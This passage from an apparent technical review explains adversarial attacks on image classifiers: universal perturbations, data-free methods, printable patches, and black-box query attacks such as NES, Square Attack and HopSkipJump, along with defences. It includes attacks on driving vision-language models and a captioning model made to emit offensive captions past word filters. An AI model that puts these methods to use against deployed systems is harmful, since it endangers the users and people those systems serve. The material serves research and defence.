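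Liu and colleagues also write that iterative attacks need more queries to the target. That's true if computing each gradient requires querying the target, but an attacker with a copy of the model can compute gradients on the copy instead. Without a copy, even one gradient can take many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and estimating the slope for each by nudging it up and down takes 6,144 queries. An attack that used only this one gradient would be one-shot if we count gradients, but not if we count queries.

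In the sense of one gradient computation, the targeted L-BFGS attack is one-shot only for its first step, and the update rule shows why. The attacker minimises

$$F(x) = \lambda\, d(x, x_0) + J(f, x, c'),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the clean image, $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts, and $c'$ is the class the attacker wants. Each step has the form

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \eta_k H_k \nabla F(x^{(k)}),$$

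where $\eta_k$ is a step length and $H_k$ is a matrix that corrects for curvature. L-BFGS estimates this correction from the way the gradient has changed over recent steps. At the start there are no recent steps, so $H_0$ is just a multiple of the identity matrix and leaves the direction alone. If $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, its slope at $x_0$ is zero. The first step therefore follows $-\nabla_x J(f, x_0, c')$, the direction of the explanation $w_{c'}$.

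The match ends after the first step, because the distance term then pulls the image back towards $x_0$ and the matrix changes the direction. Stopping after that step would leave the attacker with an ordinary gradient step, since L-BFGS needs at least two gradients to estimate curvature. The attack isn't one-shot in the other sense either, because the algorithm doesn't limit the attacker to one chance. The survey pairs iterative attacks with a different explanation method, integrated gradients, which combines gradients from many points along a path.

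If "one-shot" means one gradient computation, the label gives a good idea of computing time. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wong and colleagues, training with 7-step PGD requires eight gradient computations per image, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while single-step training requires two. Training with PGD should therefore take four times as long, and the measured times were 105 and 25 seconds per epoch. The saving matters when someone has to make millions of adversarial examples, but it's negligible for a single image. At the speed of those training runs, a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts, which requires 500 gradient computations, takes about an eighth of a second per image on one 2018 graphics card, provided the attacker processes many images together.

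The number of gradients doesn't determine how many tries the attacker gets, and the tries may matter more. Suppose FGSM, a single-step attack, works on 65% of pictures. Sending the same picture again is pointless, because FGSM produces the same perturbation every time. But an attacker who can submit five different pictures and needs only one success has a $1 - 0.35^5$, or 99.5%, chance of getting it if the outcomes are independent. To match that with only one try, an attacker would need an iterative attack that almost never fails.

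## One perturbation per input or one for all inputs

FGSM and PGD need new gradients for every picture. In a universal attack, the attacker computes one perturbation in advance and adds it to every new picture.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single perturbation can change a deep network's predictions on most images. They found faint patterns that changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. They had not used these photographs to compute the patterns.

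### Finding a shared perturbation

Let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label a classifier predicts for $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution the pictures come from, such as all natural photographs. A perturbation $v$ is universal if

$$\|v\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge \rho.$$

The attacker chooses the budget $\epsilon$ and the target fooling rate $\rho$, for example 0.8. The fooling rate counts changed labels rather than errors, so a picture that the classifier got wrong before the attack and right afterwards counts as fooled. The fooling rate therefore differs slightly from the error rates usually given for FGSM and PGD.

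The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds $v$ up from many small pushes:

1. Collect $m$ sample pictures and start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next picture $x_i$. If adding $v$ already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise find the smallest extra push that changes the label: $\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2$ subject to $\hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \ne \hat{k}(x_i)$.
4. Add this push to $v$ and project the sum back into the budget.
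5. After the last picture, measure the fooling rate on the sample. Stop if it has reached $\rho$, and otherwise go through the pictures again.

Line 3 is an ordinary data-dependent attack. The researchers used DeepFool, their earlier method, which moves a picture step by step across the nearest boundary of its class. The search is therefore white-box and iterative, and it depends on the sample pictures but not on the pictures the attacker will later change.

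For example, suppose the sample has three pictures of two pixels each. The classifier changes the label of picture A once $v_1$ reaches 3, of picture B once $v_2$ reaches 2, and of picture C once $v_1 + v_2$ reaches 6. A needs a push of $(3, 0)$, and B then adds $(0, 2)$. At $v = (3, 2)$, the sum for C is still one short, and the smallest push that changes its label is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The pass ends at $v = (3.5, 2.5)$, which changes all three labels.

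With an L-infinity budget of 3, the projection cuts the first entry back to 3, and C keeps its label. An attacker who wants to fool two thirds of the pictures can stop there, but one who wants to fool more has to make further passes. If the sample also included a picture that changes its label only when $v_1$ falls to $-1$, no perturbation could fool both that picture and A. This is why the definition requires fooling most pictures, not all.

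The algorithm doesn't look for the smallest universal perturbation, and the result depends on the order of the pictures. Five random orders gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, and the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1.

### Fooling rates, sample size and transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested them on 50,000 others. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they limited the perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000. Each limit is about 4% of an average image's norm, measured the same way.

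| Network | Fooling rate, L2 limit | Fooling rate, L-infinity limit | L-infinity perturbation tried on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 54–74% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 46–51% |

The rates on the 10,000 sample pictures were within 2.5 percentage points of these, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted to the sample. Smaller samples also work, but less well. With 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the perturbation still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives a rate of about 50% for 2,000 pictures. Akhtar and Mian describe another method that also needs only a few pictures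 and is based on how a network's internal features respond to small input changes.

The last column shows that the perturbations transfer, most strongly between similar networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. An attacker who doesn't know the target would do best to compute the perturbation on one of those two, because perturbations from either fooled every other network more than half the time.

Newer designs are also vulnerable. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, used a gradient-free search to lower the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9%, and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%.

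### Why one perturbation fits many pictures

A universal perturbation has to be larger than one made for a single picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an L2 length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet picture. They calculate this by multiplying the length of the smallest perturbation that works for that picture by the square root of the number of input dimensions. With roughly 150,000 dimensions, this implies that the smallest perturbation has a length of about 50. The universal perturbation has a length of 2,000, which is about forty times that of the smallest perturbation and a tenth that of the random noise.

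The classifier's label changes at a decision boundary around each picture. The shared perturbation is much shorter than the random noise, so the boundaries near different pictures must line up to some extent. If they faced in unrelated directions, the best shared perturbation would have to be about as long as the noise.

The researchers tested this on CaffeNet. The smallest push $r(x)$ meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction records which way the boundary faces. They scaled the pushes for $n$ pictures to length 1 and put them side by side in a matrix:

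$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

The singular values of $N$ show how strongly the pushes concentrate in a few directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the pushes lie on one line, so only one singular value is nonzero. For randomly chosen directions, the singular values fall slowly. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, so a few directions account for most of the boundaries.

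As a check, they drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of pictures not used in the calculation, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole input space and 85% for the universal perturbation. The shared directions therefore explain a good part of the effect, though combining them correctly matters at least as much. A perturbation made for a single, randomly picked picture worked much less well on other pictures than the universal one did, and in this respect a deep network differs from the logistic classifier with 100 inputs.

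Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that when the perturbation fooled GoogLeNet, images from most classes received one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm doesn't aim for any particular label. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

Pushing every input toward the same label helps because a universal perturbation can't be adapted to each input's class. In the logistic classifier, a perturbation that lowers the score flips positive inputs but moves negative ones further into their own class, so no single perturbation can flip both. This hardly matters with 1,000 classes, because a perturbation that sent every picture to one label would fail only on the pictures that already had that label.

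### Perturbations made without training data

A universal perturbation doesn't depend on the picture under attack, but the attacker may still need thousands of other pictures to make it. The literature uses "data" for both the picture under attack and these other pictures. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, call the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues "data dependent" because it needs sample pictures. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) likewise uses "data-independent" only for methods that need no sample data. Liu and colleagues instead call an attack data-dependent if its perturbation depends on the input $x_0$, so in their sense no universal attack is data-dependent, whether or not it needs sample pictures.

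Without pictures, an attacker can't search for a perturbation that changes their labels. Mopuri and Garg instead feed the perturbation itself into the network and try to make it excite every convolutional layer as strongly as possible. The hope is that it will later drown out the features of whatever picture it accompanies. They minimise

$$L(v) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{l}_i(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \bar{l}_i(v), \qquad \|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

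where $\bar{l}_i(v)$ is the average activation in layer $i$. (The method resembles activation maximisation, a technique for explaining what parts of a network respond to.) Mopuri and Garg found that multiplying the activations worked better than adding them. If one layer has an average activation of 100 and another of 1, doubling either lowers this loss by the same amount. With a sum, doubling the weak layer's activation would count for almost nothing.

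The attacker starts from random noise and follows the gradient of $L$ while the network's weights stay fixed. Many pixels soon reach the limit of $\pm 10$, where clipping cancels further updates. Mopuri and Garg therefore shrink the pattern to $\pm 5$ every 300 steps.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the average activation with the L2 norm of each layer's activations. In the original method, the network received only values between $-10$ and 10 during the search, but a picture with values up to 255 during the attack. To address this mismatch, they added the perturbation to random noise with the same average and range as real pictures. A further version used real training pictures instead of noise.

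| Network | Random perturbation | Fast Feature Fool | New loss, no data | New loss, picture-like noise | New loss, real pictures | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
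| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 43.6% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | not given | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

On the two smallest networks, having no data lowers an attacker's fooling rate only a little. On ResNet-152, the deepest, the fooling rate is 84% with data and 30–37% without. "No data" is a slight exaggeration, because both papers used 1,000 held-out pictures to choose which version of the perturbation to keep. In the 2018 paper, these pictures came from an unrelated dataset that an attacker could easily download.

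The data-free methods have the advantage when the attacker's pictures differ from the network's training data. Mopuri and Garg ran the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on pictures of places, and used the result against a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The fooling rate was 28.2%, half that of the data-free Fast Feature Fool. The mismatch mattered less for CaffeNet, where the rate was 73.1%. When Mopuri and colleagues gave the algorithm picture-like noise, the rate fell to 10.6%, no better than a random perturbation. Fast Feature Fool is also quicker, taking about two minutes for GoogLeNet, while the data-based algorithm took almost four hours.

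The new loss doesn't use labels, so it also works on networks that don't classify. Mopuri and colleagues used it with picture-like noise to attack a network that estimates distances in street scenes. The share of pixels with a roughly correct distance fell from 83% to 46%.

### Adversarial patches

To use any of these perturbations, the attacker must be able to alter every pixel. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on faintness and put the whole attack into a sticker. This is a universal version of the replacement attack that Liu and colleagues describe. For a target class $c'$, they looked for the patch

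$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log f_{c'}\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big],$$

where $A$ rotates and scales the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pastes it onto picture $x$ at location $l$. The expectation is an average over random pictures, transformations and locations. Averaging over pictures makes the patch universal, and averaging over the rest means that nobody has to place it precisely.

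In their demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the network labelled a new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the researchers think the network learns to label the most salient object. They think the patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. They expected a detector that labels each object separately to report an extra toaster without changing its labels for the other objects.

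For a broader test, they pasted patches at random places on 400 pictures for each patch size. They optimised some patches on a single network, some on five networks together, and some on four networks to attack a fifth that was not used in the optimisation. All the patches were far more effective than a photograph of a toaster. They could also disguise a patch as a tie-dyed peace sign without losing much of its effectiveness.

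Again, the universal perturbation had to be larger. Brown and colleagues point to an earlier attack that fooled a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel in each, or 0.1% of the image. That attacker chose the pixel separately for each image and accepted any wrong label, whereas their patch had to produce a particular label anywhere on any picture, and needed to be much larger. The evidence for printed patches is also weaker than for patches pasted into images. The printed patch had some effect on an independent phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the photograph.

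### Between one input and all inputs

An attacker can also prepare one perturbation per class. For the logistic classifier, two are enough. One lowers the score by 1 and the other raises it by 1, so together they can flip the classification of every input whose score lies between $-1$ and 1. The attacker needs to know the input's class but not its exact values. Some patches also work only on certain classes. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) describes DT-Patch, a universal patch by Benz and colleagues that changes the predicted class for pictures of chosen classes but not for other pictures.

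*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration. For each of 14 driving videos, it computes a separate faint perturbation that disturbs both outputs on most of the frames. Steering changed by 29.2° on average for the most vulnerable network and 3.5° for the least, while speed changed by 11 to 22 km/h. Zhang and colleagues call the perturbation universal, but they compute it from the frames it will disturb. If "universal" requires the attacker to fix the perturbation before seeing the inputs, this attack doesn't qualify.

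A perturbation generator combines features of both kinds of attack. Baluja and Fischer's Adversarial Transformation Networks are the standard example. The attacker trains a second network, $g$, which takes a clean picture and returns an adversarial one. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\beta\, d\big(g(x_i), x_i\big) + J\big(f, g(x_i), c'\big)\Big].$$

The term with $d$ keeps the output close to the original picture, and the loss $J$ moves the target model's prediction towards the desired class $c'$. AdvGAN, a related method, adds a network trained to distinguish altered pictures from clean ones, which pushes the generator to make less noticeable changes.

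The generator $g$ needs each picture as input and produces a separate perturbation for it, so the attack is data-dependent. But the attacker computes all the gradients in advance, as in a universal attack, and perturbing a new picture takes one forward pass through $g$, without the target model. It's unclear whether to call this one-shot, since the attack itself uses no gradients of the target model, while training the generator uses many.

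### Universal attacks on newer systems

Recent work has extended universal perturbations from classifiers to larger systems. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) mainly targets SAM3, a model that can follow an object through a video. A user marks the object in the first frame. The model then stores a description of the object in memory and uses it to find the object in later frames.

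Earlier attacks tried to make the model's outline of the object disappear. Shen and colleagues found that the outline could be empty while traces of the object remained in the model's memory, so the model might find it again. They therefore attack the memory. One part of their loss makes the stored description resemble that of an empty scene, and another flattens the features that show where the object is in later frames. They add the same perturbation to every frame, with a budget of 10/255.

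On DAVIS17, a standard set of videos, SAM3 scored 92.2 out of 100 for matching the true object when the user had marked its exact shape. The attack lowered the score to 8.4, while the best earlier attack lowered it to 55.4. Tracking collapsed in 89% of the frames that the model normally handles, and the attack was about as effective when it began at the twentieth frame. Its advantage over earlier work was much smaller on the difficult MOSEv2 videos, where it lowered the score from 60.3 to 24.6 and the best earlier attack lowered it to 30.4.

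In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked the image-captioning model BLIP, which divides an image into 577 squares. He overwrote the same seven squares in every image to make the model produce a caption he chose. He reports success rates of 94–96%, including for offensive captions and for slang that gets past word filters. With only three squares overwritten, the attack succeeded 80% of the time for the word "bottle" but 24% for "dough". With seven, the rates were 98% and 86%.

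Parekh needed full access to the model but none of its training data. He made each perturbation from 20 images in a different collection, so the attack needed some data but was not specific to the test image. He tested on sets of only 50 images, which makes differences of a few points meaningless.

### Universal across models

A perturbation that works on many inputs often also works on many models, which is what the 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* means by "universal". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal" because they also transfer between networks. Mopuri and Garg claim theirs are "triply universal" because they also transfer to networks trained on other data. When they moved a perturbation from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet to one trained on pictures of places, the fooling rate changed by 4 points, compared with 19 for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues'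 perturbation.

A perturbation that works on many inputs may not work on many models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between models in a driving simulator. They put patches on a bus shelter to make three driving models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. They optimised a "universal" patch on all three models together, and it succeeded in 63.5–69.8% of cases.

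Their own figures suggest that the joint optimisation gained little, so a patch described as universal may transfer no better than one made for a single model. A patch made only for LeapVAD, one of the three models, succeeded in 71.7% of cases on that model and in 65.2% and 72.1% on the other two, beating the universal patch on all three. With only five simulated drives per combination, the differences may be noise.

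### Preparation, sharing and defence

An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation in advance and use it without seeing the input. This matters with a live camera, where there may be no time to compute gradients for each frame. The person who carries out the attack doesn't need to understand it. Brown and colleagues include a printable patch in their paper and point out that an attacker could make one offline and share it widely. *ImageNet-Patch* provides a set of ready-made patches that defenders can use to test classifiers.

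But a defender can collect a perturbation that the attacker reuses and train the network on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added them to half of the training pictures, and trained for five more epochs. When they ran their algorithm again on the new network, the resulting perturbation had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. They repeated the whole procedure, and the rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. The same network has many different universal perturbations, so learning to withstand ten of them still leaves it vulnerable to others.

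Another option is to clean the input and leave the classifier unchanged. A perturbation rectifying network is a separate network trained on known universal perturbations to remove them. Mopuri and colleagues tested one on GoogLeNet, alongside simple image filters. The rectifier was trained only on perturbations made with the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Fooling rate, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Fooling rate, new loss with picture-like noise | Fooling rate, new loss with real pictures |
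|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.5% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Rectifying network | 68.9% | 21.4% | 46.6% | 52.5% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 64.2% | 31.4% | 41.8% | 44.6% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 22.7% | 21.5% | 22.3% |

The rectifier works well against the method it was trained on and barely reduces accuracy, but it's much weaker against perturbations from another method. Smoothing works equally well against all of them but lowers accuracy by more than nine points. These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because Mopuri and colleagues didn't adapt their perturbations to them. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could include it in the search.

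A more thorough approach is to recompute the perturbation throughout training, as in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018). Ordinary adversarial training with PGD should also help, because a universal perturbation is never more harmful on average than perturbations made for each input:

$$\max_{\|v\| \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(f, x_i + v, c_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} J(f, x_i + \delta_i, c_i).$$

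On the right, the attacker can choose $\delta_i$ separately for each picture, and may use the same $v$ every time. A network that keeps the right-hand side low therefore keeps the left-hand side low too. But a network that withstands universal perturbations may still fail against FGSM.

The inequality applies only within the same budget, and the usual budget doesn't constrain a patch, whose pixels can take any value. Brown and colleagues warned that defences against small perturbations might therefore not stop patches. Researchers have since developed separate defences against patches, such as *PatchCleanser* (2021), which is designed to guarantee correct labels under any patch attack of a limited size.

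## What the attacker can see of the model

FGSM, PGD and most universal attacks need the model's weights, which companies usually keep private. A customer of an image-recognition service can only send pictures and read the answers, which may contain a probability for every class, a few of the highest scores, or only the name of the predicted class.

| What the attacker sees | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | A model that its developer has published |
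| Scores for every class | A classifier with few classes, or an encrypted model on the attacker's own hardware |
| Scores for the top k classes | Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels photographs |
| The predicted label only | A face-recognition system that reports a match or no match |
| Nothing before the final attempt | A malware filter on a victim's computer |

Every row below the first counts as black-box, but these rows differ enormously in how many queries an attack needs. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked the same Inception v3 network at three of these levels of access. Each attack had to make the network return a randomly chosen ImageNet class, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

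| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

Hiding the scores hardly lowered the success rate, but it multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. (The last row covers 100 images and the others 1,000.) Clarifai, another image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its classifiers at the time. At that price, the label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests per minute, and at that rate the attack would take 25 hours per image. Attacks now need far fewer queries, mostly because researchers found better ways to use each answer.

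### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the probability of every class can calculate the loss of any input. To find the slope for pixel value $i$, the attacker raises it slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two losses:

$$g_i \approx \frac{J(f, x_0 + h e_i, c) - J(f, x_0 - h e_i, c)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is 1 at entry $i$ and 0 everywhere else. This is a central finite difference. It's accurate but takes two queries per entry. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would take over six million.

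ZOO, an attack from 2017, uses this estimate. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) explains that ZOO passes the estimated slopes to the iterative attack of Carlini and Wagner. ZOO updates the image a few coordinates at a time to avoid computing whole gradients. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier with the methods of the time would take millions of queries.

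Their own attack uses natural evolution strategies, or NES, and changes all the pixels together. The attacker draws a random pattern $u$, with each entry from a normal distribution, and queries the model with a little of the pattern added and then subtracted. After $n$ such pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[F(x + \sigma u_j) - F(x - \sigma u_j)\big]\, u_j,$$

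where $F$ is the probability of the wanted class and $\sigma$ sets the size of the nudge. If $F$ is nearly linear close to $x$, the difference in brackets is about $2\sigma\, (g^T u_j)$, where $g$ is now the gradient of $F$. Each pair therefore contributes $(g^T u_j)\,u_j$, and the average of this over many random patterns is $g$.

A two-pixel example shows this. The gradient is again $(10, 1)$, and the patterns are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first pattern raises $F$ by 11 per unit, so it contributes $(11, 11)$. The second raises $F$ by 9 per unit, so it contributes $(9, -9)$. The average of the two contributions is $(10, 1)$, which is the gradient.

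This saves queries only by using far fewer patterns than there are pixels and accepting a poor estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, or 25 pairs, on images with 268,203 entries. The cosine similarity between such an estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01, so the two are almost at right angles. But the estimate still points slightly uphill on average, and PGD adds up many steps. The median attack took about 230 steps and 11,550 queries, which is about a forty-sixth of the queries needed for one full finite-difference gradient on an image of the same size.

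### Random search

An attacker can also skip the gradient and simply try changes. The best-known attack of this kind is the Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. It measures progress by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The attack has succeeded once the margin is negative. Under an L-infinity limit it runs as follows:

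1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with one random sign per colour channel.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
4. Go back to line 2, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

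For example, if each of the first squares covers 5% of a 224×224-pixel image, it is 50 pixels wide. The schedule halves the area eight times over 10,000 queries, so the last squares are 3 pixels wide.

The researchers based each design choice on something they had noticed about successful attacks. Successful L-infinity perturbations usually have almost every pixel at the limit, so the search only tries changes of that size. Squares suit networks with convolutional filters, which respond to small patches of neighbouring pixels. The stripes alone are surprisingly harmful. In a later test on Inception v3, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found in *SoK* that about 35% of untargeted Square Attacks succeeded on the first query, before the attacker had learned anything from the model.

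Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier L-infinity attack on several ImageNet networks. It also beat gradient-based white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks. Gradient-free search is still in use, for example in the 2026 universal attack of Wang and colleagues.

### When only the top scores are visible

A service with thousands of labels usually returns scores for only the most likely ones. This makes little difference to an untargeted attack, because the correct class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds, and the attacker can watch its score fall. A targeted attack is harder because the wanted class usually isn't on the list, so the attacker can't see whether its score is rising.

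Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting with an image that already has the target label on its list, such as a photograph of a dog when the attacker wants a picture of skiers to count as a dog. The attacker then alternates between moving every pixel as far toward the skiing picture as possible without losing "dog" from the list, and using NES to raise the score for "dog" again. The photograph gradually comes to look like the skiing picture while "dog" stays on the list.

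They tried this on Google Cloud Vision, which returned a list of labels that varied in length, with scores that didn't add up to one. Google hadn't published the full set of labels. With a budget of 0.1, the service labelled the altered skiing picture "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a demonstration on one picture, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would work on that service.

### Attacks that see only the label

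When an attacker sees only the predicted label, not the scores, most small changes to an image have no visible effect. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so label-only attacks operate near it.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduces the Boundary Attack. The attack starts with an image of noise that the model already labels differently from the original picture, or, if the attack is targeted, with a picture of the wanted class. In each round the attacker takes a random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise returns to the old one. The image gradually moves along the decision boundary and closer to the original.

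The attacker adjusts the step sizes based on the results. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways steps from it should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature, and the attacker shortens them.

The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, between the results for DeepFool ($0.75 \times 10^{-7}$) and the attack of Carlini and Wagner ($2.2 \times 10^{-7}$). But the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries (forward passes) per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 backward ones. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the picture clearly showed a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the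 network still labelled it a dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. Those models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For most pictures the perturbations were much larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

The Boundary Attack wastes information, because it throws away every step that fails. HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, learns from failures too. It first finds a point $x$ on the boundary by bisection: take one image with the right label and one with a wrong label, query the midpoint, and keep halving. It then sends $B$ random probes around that point and averages them:

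$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the probe gets a wrong label and $-1$ if it gets the right one. Probes on the wrong-label side count as they are, and the others count in reverse. All of them then lean towards the wrong-label side, their sideways parts cancel, and what remains points straight away from the boundary. The method only works there. Deep inside a class every probe returns the same label and the average is just noise.

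The attacker steps in the direction of $\hat v$, halving the step until the resulting picture is misclassified, and then bisects back to a point on the boundary that is closer to the original picture. The number of probes starts at 100 per round and grows with the square root of the round number. The next table gives the median L2 length of the perturbation at three query limits for a ResNet on each dataset.

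| Data and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
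| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of length 9.75 typically changes each pixel value by about 6 brightness levels out of 255, and one of length 0.84 by about half a level. So after 1,000 queries, the perturbation is fairly faint for an untargeted attack but still obvious for a targeted one. Chen and colleagues compare HopSkipJump with white-box attacks and find similar perturbation sizes on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The comparison favors HopSkipJump, because its untargeted version is measured against targeted white-box attacks. Its targeted version didn't match the white-box attacks within 25,000 queries.

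The default probe length $\delta$ is the current distance to the original divided by the number of input entries. For a 224-pixel image at a distance of 9.75, a probe of this length changes a typical pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level. An ordinary image file can't store changes that small, so an attacker who has to upload files to a real service would need larger probes and get less accurate directions.

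### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker who can't query the target at all usually attacks a surrogate, a model the attacker holds, and hopes that the finished image also fools the target. Because the surrogate's weights are available, the attacker can use any white-box attack on it.

The attacker still needs a surrogate that resembles the target. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) distinguishes two ways of getting one. In a pure black-box attack, the attacker trains the surrogate on some or all of the target's training data, with the original labels. In an adaptive black-box attack, the attacker replaces the original labels with the target's outputs for the same images. The surrogate then also learns the target's mistakes, which makes transfer more likely. An attacker at the bottom level can't use the adaptive method because it requires querying the target.

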